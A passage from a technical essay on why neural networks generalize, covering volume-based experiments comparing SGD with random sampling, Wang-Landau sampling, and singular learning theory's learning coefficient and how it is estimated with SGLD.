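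Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the remaining similarity to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had also started SGD from weights between −1 and 1, which are unusually large for such a network. Large weights give large outputs, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly. The gradient is then almost zero too, and SGD effectively stops while some training images are still close to the boundary between the classes.

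To check this, Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 by random draws, all of which fit the same 16 images of zeros and sevens. With the large starting weights, the SGD networks scored 83.6 percent on test images and the randomly drawn networks scored 82.8 percent. With a standard initialization, the SGD score rose to 96.3 percent. The score for random draws didn't change, because multiplying all the weights of a ReLU layer by a positive constant doesn't change which class gets the higher output.

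Peleg and Hein also started SGD from random networks that already fit the training images perfectly. Further training improved test accuracy in almost all cases. They conclude that the functions SGD finds, which generalize well, occupy only a small part of the volume of networks that fit the training data. This is strong evidence against the volume hypothesis for tiny training sets. However, guessing between two classes gives 50 percent accuracy, so the random networks achieved most of SGD's improvement over chance without gradient training.

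Sorting by loss also made the results depend on how the loss was normalized. Chiang and colleagues had reported that random solutions improve with width when networks are compared at the same normalized loss. Peleg and Hein repeated this with a different normalization, which divides a network's output by an estimate of how steeply it can change with the input, and the trend reversed. They based their main conclusions on plain test accuracy instead. By that measure, extra width helped SGD but made little difference to random solutions, so the benefit of width in these experiments came from the optimizer. Extra depth always hurt random solutions and either hurt SGD or left it unchanged.

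All of these experiments used at most 32 training examples. Peleg and Hein could not use many more, because the compute needed for guessing grows exponentially with the size of the training set.

### Wang-Landau sampling

With larger training sets, random sampling too rarely finds a network that fits the data, so measuring volumes requires another method. Estimators that start from one trained network, like Scherlis and Belrose's, don't give the total volume of all solutions with a given test accuracy. An algorithm that the physicists Fugao Wang and David Landau published in 2001 can estimate such totals. Physicists use it to count the states a system has at each energy level, including levels so rare that ordinary simulation never reaches them.

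Pakman and colleagues applied it to networks in which each weight is either +1 or −1, so volume becomes a count of weight settings. Let $A$ be the number of training images a network gets right and $Q$ its test accuracy, grouped into narrow bins. The unknown is $g(A,Q)$, the number of weight settings with that combination of scores. A network chosen at random from those with a perfect training score, $A_{\max}$, will most probably have the test accuracy $Q$ at which $g(A_{\max},Q)$ peaks.

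A plain random walk through the settings would spend nearly all its time among networks that perform at chance. The Wang-Landau algorithm pushes the walk away from wherever it has already been:

1. Set the estimate of $g$ to 1 for every combination, start an empty histogram of visits, and set an update factor $f$ to $e \approx 2.718$.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new scores $(A',Q')$.
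3. Accept the change with probability $\min\big(1,\; g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\big)$, using the current estimates. Otherwise keep the old weights.
4. Multiply the estimate of $g$ for the walk's current combination by $f$, and add one visit to the histogram there.
5. When the histogram is nearly flat, for instance when its lowest count is at least 80 percent of the average, empty it and replace $f$ by $\sqrt{f}$. Repeat from step 2 until $f$ is very close to 1.

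While the estimates are fixed, the walk visits each combination in proportion to its true count divided by its estimated count. It visits a combination too often if the estimate is too low, and each visit raises the estimate. Once the visits are even, the estimates are proportional to the true counts. This gives only ratios of volumes, which are enough for the comparison.

Pakman and colleagues sped this up by running several walks over overlapping ranges of accuracy and letting them exchange networks. Their longest run still took 645 hours, for a training set of only 600 images.

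### When the larger region does better than SGD

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) used Wang-Landau sampling on a small network that separated two spirals of points. At very low training loss, networks with very high test accuracy occupied most of the volume. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this to house prices, images and the properties of polymers. Yang and colleagues call the logarithm of volume "entropy", a term from physics. They bounded their networks' continuous weights to keep the volume finite. For most tasks, they used a variant of the algorithm that moves all the weights at once, as in a simulation of molecules.

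For each level of training loss, Yang and colleagues found the test performance with the largest volume and compared it with the average performance of SGD at the same loss. In one test, they trained a network with 362 weights on 250 handwritten digits. At a training loss of about 0.04, the largest volume was at a test accuracy of about 76 percent, while SGD averaged 68 percent. The high-volume networks also did better than SGD on most of the other tasks, and slightly better or about as well on the polymer task.

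Yang and colleagues present this as an explanation of why networks generalize, since solutions that generalize well take up most of the space at low loss. It supports the volume hypothesis as Pakman and colleagues define it. But it fits poorly with the premise that training lands in the larger region, because SGD ended up elsewhere and did worse. When Yang and colleagues replaced SGD with a slow, noisy simulation of the digit network, test accuracy rose slowly toward 76 percent, even between moments with nearly the same training loss. Volume seems to describe where a network would drift given enough time, and SGD may stop well before then.

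*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, by the same group, draws a similar conclusion about grokking, the delayed jump in test accuracy. It compares gradient training to cooling a liquid so fast that it sets as glass, with the network stuck for a while in a solution that doesn't generalize. The group found an even larger advantage for high-volume networks in grokking. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* found that local volume shrank while a network grokked, but the two results are compatible because the group's method adds up all the networks with a given test performance.

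### Does more data close the gap?

SGD did much better than random draws when trained on 16 images, but worse than the typical high-volume network when trained on 250. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the difference. They used three architectures with about 76,000 to 152,000 binary weights, and trained on 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST or from Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small pictures of clothing. Both sets have ten classes, so guessing gives 10 percent accuracy. For comparison, they trained the same architectures with gradient descent adapted to binary weights, using either the full training set or small batches at each step.

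The table below shows test accuracy for their base model with full-batch training. The last column is the error rate of random sampling divided by that of gradient descent.

| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
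| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

The gap shrank between 30 and 300 images for every architecture, on both datasets and with both kinds of training. Between 300 and 600 images, it widened in four of the twelve comparisons. The clearest increase was for the deeper network on MNIST with full-batch training, from 8.3 points to 12.6. Most of the other increases were about a point or less, small compared with the variation between training runs. The density of networks that fit the data also became more sharply peaked as the data grew, so random draws differed less in test accuracy.

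Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias dominates when data are scarce and that volume matters more as data accumulate. I put less weight on this than they do, because a gap in percentage points has to shrink as both methods approach 100 percent accuracy. For one architecture on MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so the optimizer's relative advantage grew. It also grew for the other two architectures on MNIST, but it shrank for all three on Fashion-MNIST. Gradient descent was more accurate in every comparison, by at least 5.4 percentage points.

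Dataset size also can't fully explain the conflicting results. Yang and colleagues found that high-volume networks did better than SGD with 250 digits, and Pakman and colleagues found the reverse with 300. On the spirals, Yang and colleagues saw the advantage with only 40 training points, barely more than Peleg and Hein used. The networks differ more obviously in size, with 362 weights against about 76,000. Yang and colleagues report that the advantage of high-volume networks shrinks as networks get wider, and on one spiral task it disappeared at 1,000 neurons per layer. That suggests wide networks, which are closer to the ones people use, may depend more on the optimizer. The binary weights are another difference, and Pakman and colleagues say explicitly that their networks are not a model of large-scale training.

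### Why random networks generalize at all

Even where they did worse than SGD, random networks that fit the training data did far better than chance. A short argument in the style of the theory that Pakman and colleagues review explains why. Suppose the correct labels come from a function with prior probability $p$, and call a function bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of new inputs. A bad function fits $n$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^n \le e^{-\epsilon n}$. On average, then, the bad functions that survive the training set hold at most $e^{-\epsilon n}$ of the prior. The correct function always survives, so the survivors hold at least $p$ in total. Dividing one by the other gives

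$$P(\text{a random fitting network is bad}) \;\le\; \frac{e^{-\epsilon n}}{p},$$

which becomes small once $n$ is well above $\ln(1/p)/\epsilon$. If the correct function takes 1,000 bits to specify, meaning that $p = 2^{-1000}$, about 7,000 examples are enough for an error rate below 10 percent. The number of weights appears nowhere in the formula. It matters only through $p$.

So the question becomes how large $p$ is. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, answer it for ReLU networks with $D$ layers of $W$ neurons and continuous weights drawn uniformly from a bounded interval. Suppose that a much smaller network, with $d$ layers of $w$ neurons, already computes the correct function to good accuracy. One can embed it in the large network in a huge number of ways. Roughly speaking, only the weights that feed into the embedded neurons have to stay near particular values, which is about $wW$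 weights per layer instead of $W^2$. The rest can vary freely. With high probability, a random fitting network then errs on a fraction of new inputs no larger than about

$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

up to logarithmic factors and constants. The bound adapts to the smallest network that can do the job, even though the sampling rule has no built-in preference for small networks. A weaker version holds when some of the training labels are wrong.

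A bound like this doesn't show that random sampling is as good as gradient descent. In a simpler model, matrix factorization, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that random sampling gets worse as width increases, until it does worse than gradient descent, and gets better as depth increases. Peleg and Hein had found almost the opposite for depth and no effect of width, while Pakman and colleagues found that random sampling improved with width in binary networks. The effect of architecture on volume evidently depends on the problem, and nobody has a rule for predicting it.

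Pakman and colleagues also object to treating volume as the fundamental explanation. Whether a solution generalizes well depends on which new inputs are tested and what the right answers are, so the training set alone doesn't determine it. The claim that solutions that generalize well have large volume therefore has no definite meaning without a test distribution. They prefer to start from simplicity bias, the tendency of random weights to produce simple functions, which depends only on the architecture and the distribution of weights. If the correct function is simple, it will have a large volume, and good generalization follows.

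This is more than a change of wording if simplicity can be measured separately from volume. Mingard and colleagues measured simplicity by counting the inputs that have a close neighbor with a different label. Functions with few such inputs had higher posterior probabilities and made fewer test errors. But a simple function can still be wrong on inputs outside the training distribution. For example, "go to the corner" is at least as simple as "go to the cheese".

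### From test accuracy to goals

The test images in these experiments came from the same source as the training images, so test accuracy can't distinguish policies like the two in the maze example. Madhow and Wang's bound has the same limitation, since it holds whichever of the two policies a random network computes.

Training methods can have similar accuracy and still produce substantially different functions. Mingard and colleagues tested SGD, their approximate posterior, and the neural tangent kernel, an idealization of gradient descent with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps. The kernel's average test error was 1.69 percent, compared with 1.61 percent for the posterior and 1.88 percent for SGD, but the functions it found accounted for only 65.8 percent of the SGD runs. These differences appeared on inputs like the training data. Differences in goals could be much larger,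 since the training data don't constrain what a policy does when the goals conflict.

With a small change, Wang-Landau sampling could be used to study goals directly. The requirement of zero training errors would become near-optimal reward in the training mazes, and $Q$ would be the share of mazes with moved cheese in which the policy still goes to the corner. The peak of $g$ would then show whether random policies that do well in training mostly seek the corner or the cheese, and training a few hundred agents would show whether they split the same way. Runs on image classifiers with 76,000 binary weights take weeks, so a first attempt would need a very small maze and network.

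## The learning coefficient as a measure of degeneracy

The volume of a low-loss region depends on the loss tolerance, the prior and the coordinates, and the curvature-based formula for it fails if any direction is flat. Singular learning theory therefore measures how quickly the volume shrinks as the tolerance decreases.

Let $K(\theta)$ be the excess loss, meaning the loss at $\theta$ minus its lowest value. The loss here is an average over the whole distribution that the training examples come from, so it doesn't depend on which examples happened to be drawn. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the settings with $K(\theta) \le \epsilon$. Watanabe showed that if $K$ is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point, then as $\epsilon$ goes to zero

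$$V(\epsilon) \sim c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number. The whole number $m$ is the multiplicity, and $c$ is a constant. When $m = 1$, halving a small tolerance divides the volume by $2^{\lambda}$, so it takes $\lambda$ more bits to specify the region. A region with a lower $\lambda$ shrinks more slowly as the tolerance decreases, so a lower $\lambda$ means more degeneracy.

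### Small cases

Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, each between −1 and 1. The table gives the area of the low-loss region for three possible excess losses.

| Excess loss | Shape of the region | Area at $\epsilon = 0.0001$ | Area at $\epsilon = 0.000001$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^2+b^2$ | disc | 0.0003 | 0.000003 | 1 | 1 |
| $a^2$, with $b$ free | strip | 0.04 | 0.004 | 1/2 | 1 |
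| $a^2b^2$ | cross | 0.22 | 0.032 | 1/2 | 2 |

The disc has radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and area $\pi\epsilon$. The strip is $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$ wide and 2 long. The cross contains every point with $|ab| \le \sqrt{\epsilon}$, and integrating over $a$ gives its area as

$$4\sqrt{\epsilon}\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right).$$

The cross has the same exponent as the strip because each of its arms, away from the center, is a thin strip. The arms widen toward the crossing, and this extra area produces the logarithm. At the looser tolerance, the cross already has about 700 times the area of the disc.

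The loss $a^2b^2$ is the mean squared error of a very small network that takes an input $x$ and outputs $abx$, when the correct output is always zero and the average of $x^2$ is 1.

A minimum can be degenerate without having an exactly flat direction. With a single weight $w$ and excess loss $w^4$, only $w = 0$ is optimal. But at $\epsilon = 0.0001$ the low-loss region runs from −0.1 to 0.1, which is ten times as long as it would be for $w^2$. In general the region's length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. The curvature formula can't give this value, because the second derivative at the minimum is zero.

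If the excess loss is a product of even powers, $w_1^{2k_1} w_2^{2k_2} \cdots$, then $\lambda$ is the smallest $1/(2k_j)$, and $m$ is the number of weights that attain this minimum. Other losses require a change to coordinates in which the loss becomes such a product, along with a correction for how the change stretches volume. For $a^2+b^2$, substituting $a = u$ and $b = uv$ gives $u^2(1+v^2)$. The factor $1+v^2$ is never zero, so it does not affect the exponent. The area element becomes $|u|\,du\,dv$, and the extra factor of $|u|$ raises the exponent from 1/2 to 1. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable coordinates always exist, but finding them for a large network is infeasible.

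A lower exponent guarantees a larger region only once the tolerance is small enough. A shallow bowl with loss $10^{-6}(a^2+b^2)$ fills the square at $\epsilon = 0.0001$, so it has far more area than the cross even though its $\lambda$ is twice as high. The cross becomes larger only when $\epsilon$ falls below about $2.4 \times 10^{-10}$. $\lambda$ is therefore informative about a real network only if the tolerances that matter in training are small enough for the exponent to outweigh the constant $c$.

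### Why networks fall below d/2

Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models. In a regular model, different parameters give different predictions, and the excess loss curves upward in every direction at the best setting. The ellipsoid formula then gives a volume proportional to $\epsilon^{d/2}$, so $\lambda = d/2$. The curvatures affect only the constant $c$, so every minimum of a regular model has the same $\lambda$.

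Each exactly flat direction removes one factor of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ from the volume of the low-loss region. If $k$ independent directions are flat and the loss is quadratic in the remaining $d-k$, then $\lambda = (d-k)/2$. If the loss grows more slowly in some of those remaining directions, for example as $w^4$, $\lambda$ is lower still.

Some flat directions exist at almost every point of a network's parameter space, such as those from rescaling the layers of a ReLU network. These lower $\lambda$ for all solutions alike. Others appear only at particular solutions or on particular data. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) lists several. If a ReLU neuron never activates on the data, its outgoing weights can take any value. If two neurons have the same incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. Degeneracies like these can give two solutions different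 values of $\lambda$. Swapping neurons generally does not affect $\lambda$, because it only produces separate copies of the same region.

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives an upper bound on $\lambda$ for networks with one hidden layer and more neurons than their task requires. At the solutions the bound covers, each weight of a necessary neuron adds 1/2, as in a regular model. The redundant neurons add much less, and Kurumadani compares working out their contribution to shopping on a fixed budget.

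The simplest case is a network with one input, one output and a correct output that is always zero. Let the hidden neurons use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. A neuron with incoming weight $b$ and outgoing weight $a$ computes

$$a\tanh(bx) = abx - \tfrac{1}{3}ab^3x^3 + \tfrac{2}{15}ab^5x^5 - \cdots,$$

so when $b$ is small, the higher powers of $x$ hardly affect the output. In the shopping rule, each incoming weight adds 1 to the budget. The powers of $x$ are the items for sale, and their prices are their exponents, 1, 3, 5 and so on. The bound on $\lambda$ is half the number of items that the budget can buy. With 100 neurons the budget is 100, which buys exactly ten items, since $1+3+\cdots+19 = 100$. Hence $\lambda \le 5$, whereas a regular model with the same 200 weights would have $\lambda = 100$.

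With one input, the bound matches exact values from earlier work. With two or more inputs, it can be too high. It also assumes that the network can represent the correct function exactly and that its activation function is analytic, which excludes ReLU. When those assumptions hold, the bound is a useful check on numerical estimates, because any estimate well above it must be wrong.

### Changes of coordinates

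The learning coefficient avoids the rescaling objection that Dinh and colleagues raised against sharpness and volume. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, give a short proof. Suppose a change of coordinates is smooth and has a smooth inverse. In a small enough neighborhood, it stretches volume by a factor that always lies between two positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. The new volume $\tilde V$ therefore satisfies

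$$c_1 V(\epsilon) \le \tilde V(\epsilon) \le c_2 V(\epsilon),$$

and multiplying by a constant changes neither the exponent nor the power of the logarithm. Rescaling two ReLU layers by $\alpha$ and $1/\alpha$ is a change of this kind. The prior drops out for the same reason, provided that it is smooth and positive at the solution. The proof needs the limit of small $\epsilon$, and at any fixed tolerance the volume itself still changes.

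A change without a smooth inverse can alter $\lambda$. Writing $w = v^3$ turns the loss $w^2$ into $v^6$ and lowers $\lambda$ from 1/2 to 1/6, although the model can still compute exactly the same functions. Like volume, then, the learning coefficient measures complexity for one particular architecture. Lau and colleagues construct a model with a single weight $w$ between 0 and 1 that makes this vivid:

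$$f(x,w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8) f_2(x).$$

Let $f_1$ be the identity function and $f_2$ a random lookup table. If the correct function is $f_2$, the squared error near $w = 0$ grows like $w^{16}$, so $\lambda = 1/16$. If it is $f_1$, the error near $w = 1$ grows like $(1-w)^2$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. The lookup table has the lower learning coefficient even though it takes far longer to describe.

Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived, because the weights of a real network act more like the source code of an algorithm than like a dial between two finished algorithms. They conjecture that $\lambda$ might track a more universal notion of simplicity in neural networks.

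### When the loss splits into parts

Suppose the weights fall into two groups, $u$ and $v$, and the excess loss is a sum $K_1(u) + K_2(v)$. Then the learning coefficients add. The easiest way to see this is through an integral that appears in Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*:

$$Z(t) = \int e^{-tK(\theta)}\,\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta \;\sim\; C\,t^{-\lambda}(\log t)^{m-1}.$$

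Settings with an excess loss far above $1/t$ add almost nothing to the integral, so $Z(t)$ behaves like the volume at tolerance $1/t$ and has the same exponent. If the loss is a sum and the prior treats the two groups independently, the integral is the product $Z_1(t)Z_2(t)$. Multiplying powers of $t$ adds their exponents, which gives

$$\lambda = \lambda_1 + \lambda_2, \qquad m = m_1 + m_2 - 1.$$

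For example, $a^2 + b^2$ has $\lambda = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1$, and $a^2b^2 + w^4$ has $\lambda = 3/4$ and $m = 2$. The coefficient of a product of two such terms is the smaller of their two coefficients, so $a^2b^2$ has $\lambda = 1/2$.

If a policy needed an extra mechanism with its own weights and its own share of the loss, the sum rule would give the exact amount that mechanism adds to the learning coefficient. The loss of a real network rarely separates this way, since an error in one part usually changes the effect of an error in another. The rule is therefore more reliable for understanding simple models than for measuring how much each part of a trained network contributes.

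### The coefficient of one solution

The local learning coefficient (LLC) comes from applying the volume law to a small ball around one solution $\theta^*$. The solution must be a local minimum, with no lower loss anywhere in the ball.

*Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that the learning coefficient of a region equals the smallest local value within it, so a larger ball can lower the result but never raise it. Take the loss $a^2b^4$ and the solution $a = 0$, $b = 0.5$. In a ball of radius 0.3, $b$ stays away from zero, so the loss behaves like $a^2$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. A ball of radius 0.6 also includes solutions with $b = 0$, where $\lambda = 1/4$. Lau and colleagues assume that no equally good setting in the ball is more degenerate than $\theta^*$, so that the ball's coefficient is that of $\theta^*$ itself.

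One can therefore compute the LLC separately at a cheese-seeking policy and at a corner-seeking policy. But if every training maze has cheese in the corner, both values reflect only behavior in such mazes.

### Estimating the LLC with a noisy walk

The integral $Z(t)$ also suggests a way to measure $\lambda$. If we draw settings with probability proportional to $e^{-tK(\theta)}\varphi(\theta)$, the average excess loss is the derivative of $-\log Z(t)$, which is about $\lambda/t$. Multiplying the average by $t$ therefore gives $\lambda$. The estimator of Lau and colleagues applies this with $t = n\beta$, where $n$ is the number of examples:

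$$\hat\lambda(\theta^*) = n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[L_n(\theta)\big] - L_n(\theta^*)\Big), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}.$$

The expectation is over settings drawn with probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-n\beta L_n(\theta) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2\Big).$$

The second term in the exponent keeps the samples near the solution. The factor $\beta$ is an inverse temperature. Setting it below 1 weakens the influence of the data, so the samples spread out more than they would in the ordinary posterior.

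To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise:

1. Start at the solution $\theta^*$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of examples.
3. Update the weights with step size $\eta$,
$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\Big(-n\beta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(\theta) + \gamma(\theta^*-\theta)\Big) + \text{noise},$$
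where the noise is Gaussian with variance $\eta$ in every coordinate.
4. Repeat thousands of times and discard the early part of the walk, before the loss has leveled off.
5. Average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at $\theta^*$, and multiply by $n\beta$.

A quadratic loss shows what this procedure counts. In a direction with curvature $h$, the samples have variance $1/(n\beta h + \gamma)$, so that direction adds

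$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}$$

to the estimate. A steep direction adds almost 1/2 and a flat one adds nothing. A direction whose curvature equals $\gamma/(n\beta)$ adds 1/4.

Lau and colleagues trained a network with 1.9 million weights on MNIST and obtained estimates of around 1,000. If every direction counted in full, the value would be about 930,000. They used 60,000 images and $\gamma = 100$, so a direction with a curvature of about 0.018 counts for half. Their walks were only 400 steps long, so some shallow directions may have contributed less than they should. Even so, the gap is so wide that most of the network's directions are evidently flat or nearly flat at the scale of the measurement.

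### How the settings can mislead

The number of examples $n$ and the inverse temperature $\beta$ matter mainly through their product. Samples around a solution with learning coefficient $\lambda$ have an average excess loss of about $\lambda/(n\beta)$. With a million examples and $\beta = 1/\log n$, $n\beta$ is about 72,000, so samples around a solution with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ average about 0.014 above the minimum loss. If $n\beta$ is too small, the walk covers too wide an area, where the volume law may not hold. If it is very large, the walk needs tiny steps, and any error in the measured loss is multiplied by $n\beta$.

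Estimates of the learning coefficient can converge extremely slowly when the multiplicity is above 1. For the loss $a^2b^2$, Cai calculates that an exact sampler with $n\beta = 10{,}000$ and a loose tether would give about 0.43, although the true value is 0.5. The shortfall shrinks only with the logarithm of $n\beta$, so by Cai's formula, reducing it to 0.01 would take an $n\beta$ of about $10^{41}$.

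Lau and colleagues found that the step size is the most important setting. If the steps are too small, the walk doesn't spread out fully in the time available, and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, the walk overshoots, which inflates the estimate or sends it to infinity. Cai calculates the exact error for the loss $w^2$. If the gradient moves the weight 10 percent of the way back to the minimum at each step, the estimate settles at 0.526 instead of the true value of 0.5, and at 20 percent it settles at 0.556.

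This is harder in a network, because its curvatures can differ by many orders of magnitude. The steepest direction limits the step size, and a direction with a thousandth of that curvature needs about a thousand times as many steps. Lau and colleagues recommend checking that the loss along the walk has leveled off, because even a slow upward drift can mean the estimate is much too low. They also calculate how often a sampler that rejects steps with large numerical errors would have accepted the steps taken. They aim for 90 to 95 percent, and a lower rate means the steps are too large.

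If the tether is too weak, the walk may move into a region with lower loss than $\theta^*$, and the estimate can become negative. If it is too strong, it hides the shallower directions, as the quadratic formula shows. Lau and colleagues suggest values of $\gamma$ from 1 to 10 for difficult cases, though they used 100 for MNIST and for a small language model.

Watanabe proved that a version of the estimator is correct on average as $n$ grows, provided that the samples come from a neighborhood with a hard boundary, but the Gaussian tether has no such boundary. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the tethered version converges to the same value under suitable conditions on $\gamma$. Their experiments are consistent with this, but they have not proved it.

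The LLC doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, but estimates of it can. When Lau and colleagues rescaled the layers of a small ReLU network over eight orders of magnitude, the estimate stayed the same only after they had adjusted the step size for each layer by hand. Otherwise, the estimator's random walk would have needed impractically small steps.

### Checks against exact values

Nobody knows the true learning coefficient for most networks. The main exception is the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row with no nonlinear function between them. The network can compute only linear functions, but its loss is highly degenerate, because inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers leaves the output unchanged. Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for the learning coefficient of these networks in 2024. In random examples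 that Lau and colleagues generated, the coefficient fell as the networks became deeper, even though the number of weights increased.

Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with Aoyagi's formula for networks of up to 100 million weights and found close agreement, both at solutions they constructed and at solutions that SGD found. However, the formula gives the smallest LLC among all optimal solutions, and they tested randomly chosen solutions, whose true LLCs could have been higher than that minimum.

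Hitchcock and Hoogland closed this gap by constructing solutions whose exact LLC they could calculate. They tested five samplers on the most degenerate solutions of each network and on more typical ones. Plain SGLD estimated the LLC accurately at typical solutions but underestimated it at the most degenerate ones. Two adaptive samplers, which adjust the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients, overestimated it at typical solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain why. Both errors exaggerate the difference in degeneracy between the two kinds of solution. The estimates may therefore be more reliable for ranking two solutions than for measuring how much their degeneracy differs.

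The comparison with typical solutions used networks of at most about 10,000 weights, because the exact calculation is infeasible for larger ones. The tests at the most degenerate solutions could use networks of up to 100 million weights. In those tests, the adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD. Plain SGLD's estimates were correct on average only at step sizes where a significant share of its runs diverged.

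It is surprising that these samplers work. The loss of a deep linear network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so for two or more layers its gradient grows faster than linearly far from the origin. Theorems show that the basic Langevin method, with exact gradients, diverges in such cases, and the proofs that SGLD converges assume that the gradient doesn't grow this fast. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider it an open problem why the samplers work locally.

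Deep linear networks also lack one kind of degeneracy. Their learning coefficient always equals half the number of directions that lead away from the set of optimal solutions, whereas in general half that number is only an upper bound. For example, the loss $w^4$ has one such direction, which gives a bound of 1/2, but its coefficient is 1/4. Good results on deep linear networks therefore do not show how well the samplers handle slow growth like that of $w^4$, which nonlinear networks can have.

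Researchers still use these networks to choose sampler settings. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) tuned its sampler on a deep linear network with a known LLC before using it for a different measurement, and also found that an adaptive sampler worked better than plain SGLD. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested samplers on a four-layer language model whose true LLC is unknown, so they could check only whether the estimates were stable. Their preferred adaptive sampler gave consistent results and failed visibly when the steps were too large. Plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number.

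### Removing the noise from small batches

The usual estimator subtracts the loss at $\theta^*$, so an error in that baseline goes straight into the result. Toru Imai proposed a method in 2019 that needs no baseline. Since the average excess loss is about $\lambda/t$, differentiating once more shows that the variance of the loss is about $\lambda/t^2$. This gives

$$\lambda \approx (n\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big[L_n(\theta)\big].$$

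Adding a constant to every loss leaves the variance unchanged. But a loss measured on small batches varies from batch to batch even when the weights are fixed, and the formula multiplies that noise by $(n\beta)^2$. In Cai's test with the loss $w^2$, where the true coefficient is 0.5, batch noise raised the estimate to 6.8.

Cai removes the noise by evaluating each set of weights on several independent batches. The spread among those results shows how much of the variance comes from the batches, and the estimator subtracts that part. In the same test, the corrected estimate was 0.58, close to the 0.55 expected given the finite step size.

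The correction also changed the trend measured in real training. Cai trained five small networks on MNIST for 100 passes through the data. After 40 passes, batch noise accounted for 77.5 percent of the raw variance. The uncorrected measure kept falling until the end of training, while the corrected one reached its lowest point after 37 to 49 passes and then rose 28 to 39 percent by the end. The size of the rise depended on the tether, and Cai tested only one architecture on one dataset. The method does not remove errors that noisy gradients or large steps cause in the walk itself.

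Batch noise seems to be a smaller problem for the usual estimator, which relies on the average loss. In a small ReLU network, Lau and colleagues obtained similar estimates from SGLD and from a slower sampler that used all the data at every step.

### Estimates away from a local minimum

Researchers often estimate the LLC at many points during training, when the network is usually not at a local minimum and the definition therefore fails. Levine gives the example of a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. However strict the tolerance, the settings with lower loss remain in the region, so its volume doesn't shrink to zero. He lists the right replacement as an open problem. One candidate counts only settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the saddle's, above or below. For the saddle $a^2 - b^2$, the area of this region shrinks like $\epsilon\log(1/\epsilon)$,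 which would give $\lambda = 1$ and $m = 2$.

The estimator still produces a number at such points. On a plain slope with gradient $g$ and no curvature at all, the walk slides downhill until the tether stops it, and the estimate is

$$-\frac{(n\beta)^2\,\|g\|^2}{\gamma}.$$

With $n\beta = 10{,}000$, a gradient of length 0.001 and $\gamma = 1$, this comes to −100. Strengthening the tether to $\gamma = 100$ changes it to −1. The variance method gives +100 and +1 in these two cases, so a positive result does not prove that the network has reached a minimum.

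In Cai's MNIST networks, the usual estimate averaged about −3,160 after one pass through the data and became positive only after eight or nine passes. For the first pass, using the lowest loss from the end of training as the baseline gave about 4,320, while the corrected variance method gave 1,385. All three estimates measure how the loss responds to random changes in the weights at a distance set by the tether. They mix slope and curvature, so none of them is a learning coefficient. If an estimate changes during training, the network may have moved to a more or less degenerate solution, or only the slope of the loss may have changed.

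Scherlis and Belrose measure local volume with the KL divergence instead of the loss, partly because they consider the tether ad hoc. Their method also needs only a few samples, whereas SGLD may need many passes through the data.

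## How the Bayesian posterior trades training loss against complexity

A region with a lower learning coefficient is guaranteed to have more volume only when the loss tolerance is small enough. In Bayesian learning, that tolerance depends on the number of training examples. After $n$ examples, only parameter settings with an excess loss of around $1/n$ or less keep much of their posterior weight. More data therefore shrinks the effective size of every region, and less degenerate regions shrink faster.

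### From volume to free energy

The unnormalized posterior weight of a region $U$ is

$$Z_n(U) = \int_U e^{-nL_n(\theta)}\,\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

and its free energy is $F_n(U) = -\log Z_n(U)$. A region with lower free energy has more posterior weight, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7.

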